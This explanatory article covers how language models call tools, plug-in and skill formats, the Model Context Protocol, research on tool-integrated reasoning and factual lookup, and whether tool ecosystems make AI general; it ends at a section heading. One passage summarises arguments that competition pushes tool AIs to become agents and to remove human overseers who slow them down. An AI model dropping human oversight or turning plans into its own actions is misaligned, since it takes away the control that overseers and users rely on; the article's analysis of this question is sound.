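# Plug-ins and tool ecosystems around a core AI model

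## What a core model, a tool and a plug-in are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a model. The core model is the weights with nothing attached. It can translate a letter or summarise an article, but it cannot look up today's share price or send an email, because its training data ends at an earlier date and its only output is text.

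A developer that wants its assistant to do more can train a stronger core model or connect its existing model to tools. Tools are programs outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a booking service. Other companies make many of these tools, and a tool ecosystem of plug-ins, shared standards, directories and outside developers has grown up around the leading models. People disagree about how far tools can take a system towards general capability, meaning the ability to handle new kinds of task efficiently. They also disagree about whether a developer should build alone or let third parties build onto its model. Both disagreements depend on what happens when a model uses a tool.

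### One tool call, step by step

A core model works only from its weights and its context, which is the limited amount of text it can see at one time. It therefore has to request tools and receive their results as text. Software called the harness, or the scaffold in some papers, fills the context, reads what the model writes and runs the tools. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls the same arrangement function calling or tool calling in *Function calling*.

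Suppose that on Monday 5 October 2026 a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday morning. The harness puts that sentence into the context together with today's date and a description of each available tool. One description might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new start time. Fails if an attendee is busy.",
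  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "new_start": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-10-09T10:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for data with named fields. A tool called `find_events`, which takes a date and a name, has a similar description. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the standing instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax its models were trained on. Each description takes up space in the context, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

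To move the meeting the model needs the event's identifier, which is nowhere in the context yet. So it writes a request for the other tool and stops:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "find_events",
 "input": {"date": "2026-10-08", "attendee": "Dana"}}
```

These are the three fields that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives for a request: the tool's name, the input, and an identifier that later ties the result to the request. Anthropic's system also returns a code for why the model stopped, and the value `tool_use` tells the harness that it has work to do. The harness passes the input to the calendar program and writes the answer into the context:

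```json
{"id": "call_1",
 "result": "ev_482: Budget review, Thu 8 Oct, 15:00-15:30, with Dana"}
```

Then it runs the model again on the tool descriptions, the user's sentence, the earlier request and its result. The input now includes the identifier, so the model can generate a request for the move.

```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "move_event",
 "input": {"event_id": "ev_482", "new_start": "2026-10-09T10:00"}}
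```

The calendar program refuses, and the harness reports the refusal as text like any other result:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "is_error": true,
 "result": "Dana is busy until 11:00 on Fri 9 Oct."}
```

On its next run the model repeats the request with the new time:

```json
{"id": "call_3", "name": "move_event",
 "input": {"event_id": "ev_482", "new_start": "2026-10-09T11:00"}}
```

This time the tool succeeds:

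```json
{"id": "call_3", "result": "ev_482 moved to Fri 9 Oct, 11:00-11:30."}
```

The model runs once more and writes an ordinary sentence, "Your budget review with Dana is now on Friday at 11:00." It contains no tool request, so the loop ends and the harness shows the sentence to the user. The task took three tool calls and four runs of the model. Anthropic advises against using tools for trivial questions because these extra round trips can use more resources than the work itself.

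The model receives a tool's description and its results, but never its code. If someone swapped one calendar service for another behind the same description, nothing in the context would change. The ability to write a sensible request is in the model's weights, so a system that relies heavily on tools still depends on training. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes fixed tool descriptions and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used exactly those descriptions. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

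### Four things that people call plug-ins

People use "plug-in" loosely to mean a single tool, an installable package, a folder of instructions, or sometimes the whole system around the model. These things have different makers and run in different places.

A tool in the strict sense is one operation with one description, such as `move_event`. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that customers wrote for their own applications and run themselves. Anthropic also writes some tools, including web search and code execution, and runs them on its own servers.

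From here on, a plug-in means a package that somebody installs. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, it can contain instructions, a connection to a program that offers tools, or both. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* similarly defines a plug-in for Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, as a directory of components that the assistant loads as one unit. These can include hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as after every file edit. ChatGPT's Google Calendar plug-in, which OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes as checking availability and creating events, would suit the errand above. A plug-in's maker may be the company behind the service, the user's employer or the user.

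Where a plug-in runs depends on its components. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* distinguishes local components, which run on the user's own computer and need the desktop app, from hosted ones, which ChatGPT reaches over the internet. The two companies' package formats have become more alike. OpenAI accepts plug-ins with a Claude-compatible manifest (the file that identifies the package), according to *Package your plugin*.

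A skill package is a folder of instructions, with scripts and reference files where the task needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A company might write one that tells an assistant how its staff reschedule meetings, with nothing before nine, ten minutes between appointments and a note to everyone affected. The standard's site, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At startup the harness shows the model only the name and a short description of each package. When a task matches, the full instructions enter the context. Scripts and further files follow if the instructions call for them. A skill package opens no new connection to the outside world, so OpenAI recommends using one when the existing tools are enough. OpenAI also says that plug-ins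 add things ChatGPT can do, while skill packages record how the user wants them done. But its rules allow a plug-in to contain only skill packages, which blurs the distinction.

The harness is a different sort of object, because the other three attach to it. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of systems that carry out tasks over many steps, write such a system, an agent, as a pair:

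A = ⟨M, H⟩

M is the model, or sometimes several models, and H is the harness. They divide the harness into six parts, each of which has a role in the calendar errand. An observation interface receives the calendar's response. A context manager selects the model's input for its next run, and a control loop starts that run. An action interface sends the request to the calendar, a store keeps files and the state of the task, and a verification and governance layer could require the user to approve the new time before the calendar is changed. Model developers make harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Other companies make them too, including the open-source assistant Goose, which works with any language model.

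Installing a plug-in changes the harness and what it puts into the context. The core model's weights are the same afterwards as before.

| | What it is | Who usually makes it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | One operation with a name, a description and an input format | Application developers; the model developer for common tools such as web search | On the application's machines, a service's server or the model developer's servers |
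| Plug-in | An installable package of tools, instructions or both | Service companies, employers, users, model developers | Partly on the user's computer, partly on remote servers |
| Skill package | A folder of instructions, optionally with scripts | Anyone who knows the procedure | Instructions enter the context; scripts run wherever the harness executes code |
| Harness | The software that runs the loop around the model | Model developers and independent software companies | On the user's computer or in a data centre |

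### How the Model Context Protocol works

Function calling defines how a model calls a tool through its harness, but not how the harness connects to another company's service, such as a calendar. Without a common method, developers have to write a separate adapter for every pairing of an assistant with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this connection. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation since December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

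Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the standard's three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host creates clients, small components that each connect to exactly one server. By design, only the host holds the full conversation, so the calendar server would receive an event identifier and a time but not the rest of what the user wrote.

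An exchange begins when a client sends the server a `tools/list` request. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes, the answer gives each tool's name, description and input schema, the same information that function calling needs, so the host can copy it into the model's context. When the model writes its request, the client passes it on, here without the version and identity details that accompany every request:

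```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_event",
            "arguments": {"event_id": "ev_482",
                          "new_start": "2026-10-09T11:00"}}}
```

The server replies with content, usually text, and a field that marks whether the call failed. The specification distinguishes two kinds of failure. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A busy attendee or a date in the wrong format produces a tool execution error, and the client should pass that error to the model so it can correct the request and try again, as happened with Dana's Friday morning.

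MCP has had no sessions since July 2026. Its maintainers removed the opening handshake, and every request now carries its own version number and client details, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs continuity, for instance to keep a shopping basket open, returns an identifier, which the model has to repeat in later calls. Continuity over a long task therefore depends on keeping the identifier in the model's context. MCP does not govern what the host does with the context or how it uses the model, so two assistants connected to the same server can handle the same request differently.

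A shared standard reduces the amount of software needed to connect many assistants to many services. Connecting each of 5 assistants to each of 200 services takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 adapters if every pair needs its own. With a shared standard, each assistant needs one client implementation and each service needs one server, which makes 5 + 200 = 205 pieces of software. Adding a sixth assistant would take 200 new adapters without the standard and one client implementation with it. In general, *m* assistants and *n* services need *m* × *n* adapters without a standard and *m* + *n* pieces of software with one. A standard may not reduce the total when there are few assistants. Two assistants and two services need four pieces either way, and one assistant with 200 services needs 201 with the standard and 200 without it.

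People have less software to write, but the number of live connections stays the same. Each client serves one server, so five assistants that all use 200 services still open 1,000 connections in total. The calculation also leaves out account permissions and the work of describing a tool well enough for a model to choose it correctly. Newcomers benefit because a small company with a new assistant can reach all 200 services with one implementation.

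### Where capability sits and who may build

A developer decides how much capability to train into the model's weights and how much to leave to tools. It also decides whether outside companies may build onto the model. These two decisions are easy to confuse, but any choice on one is compatible with any choice on the other.

| | The developer builds everything | Third parties may build too |
|---|---|---|
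| Most capability sits in the core model | A chat product that answers from its weights and accepts no extensions | Paid access to a model with few tools, around which other companies write their own harnesses |
| Much capability comes from tools | An assistant with the developer's own search, code execution and file editing, closed to outside tools | An assistant with a public plug-in directory and support for MCP |

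A developer can rely on tools that it makes itself, as Anthropic does with web search and code execution. Anthropic also lets Claude Code users install plug-ins from third-party catalogues, so one developer can occupy more than one cell.

Separating the decision to use a tool from the decision about who supplies it helps avoid some bad inferences. If an experiment shows that a search engine improves a model's answers, that is a reason to attach one, but it leaves open who should supply it. If a third party's plug-in leaks a user's data, that is a reason against admitting the plug-in, but it doesn't show that the ability belonged in the model's weights, because the developer could have written its own tool.

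In practice, the second decision constrains the first in one way. Many of the most useful tools act on data that other companies hold, such as a Google calendar or the messages in a Slack workspace. A model developer can write its own connector to that data without anyone else building onto its model, but it still needs the other company's permission to connect. Training would not put next Friday's appointments into the model's weights.

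## How tools extend what a model can do

Tools let a model fetch information such as next Friday's appointments, do exact calculations, change things in the world, and store data that does not fit into its context. More training could provide some of these gains, but how much depends on the kind of gain.

### Four gains, and how far training could replace them

A model can learn stable, public facts in training, such as the boiling point of ethanol, but not a bicycle shop's current stock. When a customer asks whether the Leeds branch has a certain bicycle, the answer is in the shop's own database and may have changed an hour ago.

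Tools help with exact computation, such as finding the remaining balance on a mortgage after 113 monthly payments. A core model can work this out in text, and further training makes it better at this. But it generates each digit from a probability distribution, and one wrong digit can make every later step wrong. A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, does the arithmetic to a fixed precision every time. Training is therefore a good substitute for the tool only when the calculation is short.

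Moving Dana's meeting changed something outside the model. Training makes the model better at choosing which change to request, but it can't replace the program that edits the calendar.

Storage becomes a problem when, for example, a lawyer asks an assistant to compare 3,000 contracts that don't all fit in its context. With a file tool, the model can write a note on each contract, then search the notes. Training models with longer contexts raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of limit in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* Recurrent models carry a fixed number *B* of bits from one step to the next, so they can be in at most 2^*B* different states. Training changes how a model uses those states but doesn't add more.

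Researchers began connecting language models to tools in this way in the early 2020s. In WebGPT (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser and to cite the pages it used. In 2022, AI21 Labs proposed MRKL, a design in which a router sends each query to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a language model. For Toolformer (2023), researchers at Meta had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the resulting text.

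### Lin and Xu's proof for a code interpreter

A code interpreter might only save a model effort, or it might let the model solve problems that it otherwise could not. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue mathematically for the stronger claim. They compare a text-only model with the same model connected to an interpreter. A trajectory, in their terms, is the whole sequence that follows a prompt, including any tool calls and results. For a prompt *x*, the support of a model with probability distribution *p* is the set of trajectories *y* that it can generate at all:

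supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

Language models usually give almost any text some minute probability, so this set is too generous to be of much practical use. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which contains only trajectories whose probability reaches a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Support matters because of how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A solution that the model never attempts earns no reward. Lin and Xu adopt a theorem by Wu and colleagues that this kind of training on text alone can't add any trajectory to the starting model's support. If an interpreter enlarges the support, it adds trajectories that more text-only training would not.

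Their proof has two steps. A model with an interpreter can decline to use it, so it can still generate everything that the text-only model can. To show that it can also generate more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution needs the output of a random oracle, a black box that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. The model with the tool asks the box. The text-only model has to guess, which gives

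q_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2^(−m)

where *y\** is a trajectory that contains the correct string. With *m* = 256, the text-only model's chance is smaller by a factor of about 10^77. Any threshold ε between the two probabilities puts the solution inside one model's empirical support and outside the other's.

The random oracle makes the proof easy but limits what it shows about computation. The oracle's outputs follow no pattern, so querying it is more like looking up an unknown fact than calculating. A real function of this type, such as the cryptographic hash SHA-256, has a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out in writing. Lin and Xu address this limitation with a second theorem, about the length of that writing.

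Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget *B* is the maximum number of tokens that the prompt, the model's output and all exchanges with tools may use in total. Lin and Xu group trajectories that solve the problem by the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support if at least one of its trajectories has a probability above zero and uses at most *B* tokens.

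One of Lin and Xu's examples shows why the token budget matters. The problem concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, inscribed in a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asks how many pairs (*m*, *n*) make such a polygon possible, with *m* and *n* each from 1 to 100. The model reduced the geometry to a single equation for each pair, wrote a program of about thirty lines to test all 10,000 pairs, and gave the program's output, 940, as its answer. If testing each pair in prose took 30 tokens, testing all of them would take 300,000, far more than the 16,384 tokens allowed per response.

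The theorem generalises this. Carrying out an algorithm in prose takes more text as the problem grows, while the program stays about the same length. For any length limit, a large enough problem will make the prose too long while the program still fits, so the feasible support of the text-only model is a strict subset of the tool-using model's.

This result depends on some assumptions. It compares strategies, not answers. Adding the whole numbers up to ten million one by one is impractical in prose, but a text-only model that remembers the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gets the sum in a line. The program's length also stays constant only if the data can reach the interpreter without passing through the context. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with one short command, but the program would no longer be short if the model had to type in the million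 coefficients. Finally, the theorem requires only that the model has some probability above zero of writing the right program, which is much weaker than requiring the model to write it reliably.

### What the interpreter added in experiments

Lin and Xu tested whether the advantage appears in practice using Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter attached. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. This is ordinary reliability when *k* = 1, but with a large *k* it comes closer to measuring what the model can solve at all, which is what the theory is about.

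| Problem set | Attempts per problem | With interpreter | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so at 256 attempts the interpreter accounts for two extra problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems, is better evidence. The model with the interpreter solved 15.4% of the set that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on 1.8%, about nine problems, that the text-only model did solve. Those losses may be chance, or they may show a gap between the proof and a real system. In theory a model can always ignore its tool, but after training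 it may no longer reason in text as it did before.

The text-only results appear to come from Qwen3-8B without the extra reinforcement learning, so the missing training probably explains part of the gap at one attempt. The comparison is fairer at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu cite experiments by Yue and colleagues in which such training made text-only models more accurate on single attempts, but the trained models fell behind versions without it when both had many attempts.

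Lin and Xu also checked whether the interpreter helps only with problems that are mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. The interpreter helped most on the most algorithmic problems, but it still gave the model a lead of about 9 percentage points on the most abstract ones at 256 attempts. In one transcript, the model ran small numerical experiments to test a conjecture before looking for a proof. This suggests that exact computation can help with reasoning that is not itself computation, although the grouping relies on a language model's ratings and all the results come from one fairly small model.

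### Storing facts in the weights or looking them up

For factual knowledge, the comparison between weights and tools comes down to counting. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, for instance a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. Every possible collection of facts needs a setting of its own, because a single setting gives the same answers every time. It follows that

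P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ log₂ |V_a|

where |N| is the number of names, |V_a| is the number of values that attribute *a* can take, and the sum runs over all attributes. The numerator is simply the total number of bits in the facts. The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, as long as the facts are unrelated to each other.

In practice, a parameter holds far less information than its nominal 16 or 32 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on invented biographies and used the models' accuracy to calculate how much information they had stored. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across different depths, widths and kinds of data. This estimate comes from artificial text and models with well under a billion parameters.

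Suppose a developer wants a model to know a billion facts of 40 bits each, about the information in a random twelve-digit number. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs about 20 billion parameters to store these 40 billion bits alone. The estimate depends on how the model is trained, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured other capacities under different training conditions.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion 40-bit facts |
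|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times in training | 2 | 20 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 40 billion |
| Developer compresses the weights to 4 bits each | 0.7 | about 57 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times, amid seven times as much worthless text | about 0.05 | about 800 billion |

Twenty billion parameters is not unusually large for a language model. The training data is a bigger obstacle than model size. Showing the model a billion facts 1,000 times each, in 20-token sentences, takes 20 trillion tokens, and correcting any fact requires more training.

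A lookup procedure avoids this growth. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can answer any such question with at most eight layers if it has access to a database. The model has to identify which attribute the question is about, write the matching query with the name copied in, and copy the returned value into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names, so the same model works for a thousand people or a billion. The facts still take up space, about 5 gigabytes for the billion people in the example plus an index, but they are stored on a disk, where anyone with access can change an entry.

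The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Houliston and colleagues trained very small models, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, on invented people with four attributes each. Models that had to memorise needed about 8 more parameters per additional fact. A fact in these data carries just under 8 bits on average, so the models stored roughly 1 bit per parameter, half of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they memorised the answers even though the database was available, and they did badly on databases they had not seen. With more facts, they learned the general form of a query and could use it on new databases.

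Memorising also damaged other abilities. Houliston and colleagues took models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on up to 50,000 invented facts. The models that memorised the facts got worse at HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the smallest models lost the most. Models that learned to query the database scored almost the same as before and learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, but every answer then needs a query and a wait for the result.

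Widely useful knowledge that changes slowly still fits well in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Real facts are also related to each other, and Houliston and colleagues' models needed fewer parameters when members of the same family shared a birthplace, address and occupation. Lookup is better for very large sets of unrelated records, rare facts and anything that changes often, such as the bicycle shop's stock.

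### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish a model's scores both with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to evaluation notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The tools were web search, web page fetching, code execution and the ability to call tools from within code. The harness also condensed the context every 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from working longer on each question rather than from using the tools.

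DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a larger gain. Its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a collection of published scores. DeepSeek does not specify the tools on the model's information page. The model trails Mythos Preview by 14.1 points without tools but by only 4.7 with them. Search and code may help a weaker core model more because it has more room to improve, but the two companies used different harnesses and possibly different rules.

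When a model takes the exam with web search, its score may reflect answers it found rather than problems it solved. The exam's creators chose questions that "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval," a phrase quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Since then, people have discussed the published questions online, and a search engine can find those discussions. Anthropic blocked known sources of this kind for both search and page fetching. It then had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript, and marked an answer as wrong if the tested model had taken it from such a source. These precautions can't catch a leak on a page that nobody has identified. The model can also still find the relevant fact in a research article, which is a legitimate use of search but shows a different ability from knowing the fact.

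Even if search and code tools account for the whole 7.9 points, better core models have so far raised scores on the same exam much more. When the exam appeared in early 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, according to Live Science. Without any tools, Mythos Preview scored 48.5 points higher. But the exam consists of closed academic questions. It does not measure action in the world or include private or recent information, so it leaves out the gains from tools that training is least able to replace.

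### Calling a tool at the right time and judging the result

A tool helps only if the model calls it. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a code interpreter and found that it wrote code for only about half of 100 mathematics problems. When they began its reasoning with a sentence about using Python, the share rose to 90%. The model could already write the programs but often did not do so without prompting.

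It also used the interpreter badly. It often did a long calculation in prose and wrote code only to check it, and it often repeated the arithmetic by hand after the code gave a correct result. Li and colleagues wrote corrections for both habits into 30 worked solutions and used these as the starting point for training other models. A 32-billion-parameter model gained about 4 percentage points on average across five sets of mathematics problems and used about 30% fewer tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 8 points, to 56.4%. But the smaller model also went through reinforcement learning, and another model of the same size that was trained this way without tools averaged 56.3%. The extra accuracy may therefore come more from the reinforcement learning than from the interpreter.

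Calling a tool earlier and more often does not by itself improve accuracy. Lin and Xu adjusted their training to reward early use of code. On average, the model then made its first call about 1,000 tokens into the response, down from about 4,000, and made 3.3 calls per problem, up from 1.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

The model also has to judge the results its tools return. Li and colleagues taught their models to trust Python's arithmetic but to keep checking the logic of the code, because an interpreter will run a program even if its logic is wrong. The polygon program, for example, checked whether an equation had a solution by comparing the signs of a function at the two ends of an interval. If the function crosses zero twice in between, both ends have the same sign and the program misses both solutions. Running it again would give the same output, so only a person or model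 that understands the mathematics can tell whether 940 is the right count.

Search results are harder to judge than the output of a short program, since a page can be out of date or wrong, and the model may have nothing to check it against except its own weights. A mistaken action takes effect before anyone reads the final answer. If the calendar tool had returned two meetings with Dana and the model had picked the wrong one, the call would have succeeded and the harness would have reported no error. In a task with many calls, later steps build on that mistake.

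## Whether a model with enough tools would be general

Each tool described so far gives a model something particular, such as exact arithmetic or access to a shop's current stock. On one view, enough of these additions would amount to general capability. The modular argument for that view runs as follows:

1. Every task divides into parts that some tool can do.
2. A core model can choose the right tools and combine their results.
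3. New tools appear fast enough to meet new tasks.
4. Therefore a core model and its tools are together general.

The conclusion is about the combined system, so someone can accept it and still agree that the core model does many things badly by itself. Similarly, a building firm can put up a hospital that nobody on its staff could build alone.

### Drexler's network of services

Eric Drexler published the fullest version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs some range of tasks, such as translating contracts or designing circuit boards. AI development also consists of tasks, such as collecting data, training models and testing them, so services can take over that work too. The collection can then develop new services as people need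 them, and the range of tasks it performs can keep growing even though no single service can do everything.

Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and no existing program can read its images. One service gathers labelled images, another trains a model on them, and another compares the model's readings with those of radiologists. The finished program then joins the network of services. When a person learns to read scans, the same person goes on to read them, but Drexler separates learning from competence. The learning happens during development, and the finished program may never learn again. In his view, general ability belongs to the process that produces services. Drexler separately argued that this arrangement would be safer than a single powerful agent.

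Drexler's network of AI services differs slightly from the modular argument because it doesn't need a core model. It adds the idea of services that develop other services, which is the most promising way to supply tools for tasks that nobody foresaw.

### Dividing a task into parts

Part of a task is noticing what a list of subtasks leaves out, and this is hard to give to a tool. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close an old bridge. A structural program can calculate what load the bridge will bear, a traffic model can forecast the detours, and a legal database contains the notice period. The council will still decide badly if nobody notices that the ambulance station is on the far bank. A program that could catch such omissions for bridges, school timetables and drug trials would need substantial knowledge of all three, so it would be fairly general itself.

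The premise that enough tools would cover every task is hard to state in a useful form, because it depends on what counts as a tool. If a tool can be anything that a model calls, including a human expert or a stronger general model, then there is a tool for every task that people can do, but the generality comes from the tool. If tools have to be narrow, the premise is a substantial claim that every task can be divided among them, and a long list of tasks that can be divided this way would not prove it.

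Some tasks also can't be divided at the start, because whoever is doing them doesn't yet know what they involve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, tests how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar situations by giving them games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, the effects of the controls and even the goal by trying things.

A defender of the modular argument can reply that a player can explore the game first, then split it into parts once the rules are clearer. Some models do play this way, but the core model then has to work out the division, so the argument depends more on the core model's own ability.

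### Choosing and combining tools

A model that could choose and combine tools well for any task would already have much of the general ability that the argument is supposed to explain. Current models fall short even on familiar material. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, often did not use its code interpreter on mathematics problems, even when it could have written the program needed.

Extra tools can make a weak model worse. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 100 unfamiliar grid puzzles. It solved 31 in a plain question-and-answer loop, but only 18 in a harness with coding tools. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) found a similar limit when they had models play ARC-AGI-3 through harnesses that other models had built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the harnesses it built fairly well, but they did not raise the scores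 of the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.

Developers can train a model to use its tools better. After Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate a stronger model in the same harness, it solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 puzzles. This result supports the premise for suitably trained models, but the improvement came from changes to the model's weights.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect ability to concentrate in the part of a system that makes the choices. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed building AI systems that only give information and leave people to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Karnofsky called such a system a "tool AI", which is different from a tool that a model calls. Branwen compares tool AIs with agent AIs, which act on their own.

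His economic argument is that people slow the system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed, so a competitor has a strong reason to remove the overseer. He also argues that learning to act can make a system more intelligent, because it can learn which data to study, how long to compute, and when to consult its memory, other software or the internet. These choices improve its answers even when the user only wants information.

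Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool AI, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help. Lin and Xu used the same reasoning for their code interpreter. Branwen adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Qwen's lower score in the harness shows that a real model may not have learned this.

Drexler's services can include agents, so the essay doesn't refute him. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". But Branwen's reasoning suggests how a network of services might develop. Something has to decide which services to call, in what order, and what to do when they disagree. If a system trained to make those decisions over long tasks makes them best, customers will pay for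 it, and the network will have a general agent at its centre. Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering an AI that only makes plans. The planner is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan it can find may be one in which it acts.

### Getting new tools in time

If a person has to build a tool for each new task, the tool is built only after someone needs it, and some tools are never built because they would cost too much. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field when their training covers its knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Collecting that knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so companies start where they expect a return, as they did with programming. A heating engineer who needs a plug-in to answer a question about a boiler discontinued in 1994 may therefore wait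 a long time.

Lehmann and Vahdati's objection would apply even if the tools arrived quickly. When an engineer studies each failure and adds a tool to fix it, the engineer's understanding improves, and the engineer then builds that understanding into the system by hand. The system still can't adapt without the engineer. A tool ecosystem with thousands of developers might therefore cover new tasks quickly only because its developers are general.

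Drexler's answer would be to automate the engineer as well. The premise then depends on whether AI systems can develop new tools quickly enough without breaking what already works.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a different account of generality in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), summarise his measure as the speed at which a system learns new tasks, given limited experience and limited built-in knowledge. If one program plays a new card game well after 20 rounds and another needs 200,000 to play equally well, they end up with the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

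Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A good test therefore uses tasks that are new to both the developer and the system. ARC Prize bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it counts a system as AGI if the system can learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

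On this view, a plug-in adds a skill but doesn't make the model more general. Similarly, a Hungarian phrasebook with 10,000 sentences lets its owner say many things but doesn't make them any better at learning Finnish.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a* actions, its score for that level is

min((h / a)², 1.15)

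A system that takes 40 actions where people need 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, so a system can do any amount of calculation between moves without lowering its score.

Drexler could reply that his network acquires skills too. The program that reads the hospital's new scans is a new skill, and anyone can measure the data, time and money it took to develop. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the system and when measurement should begin. ARC Prize tests one system from the moment it is given a new task, whereas Drexler includes the work of developing a service for that task. If his network produced a reliable scan reader from 50 images in an hour, it would do well by Chollet's standard. A network that needed 100,000 images and a year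 of engineers' help would be useful but would give little evidence of general ability.

### A calculator, a chess engine and a human expert

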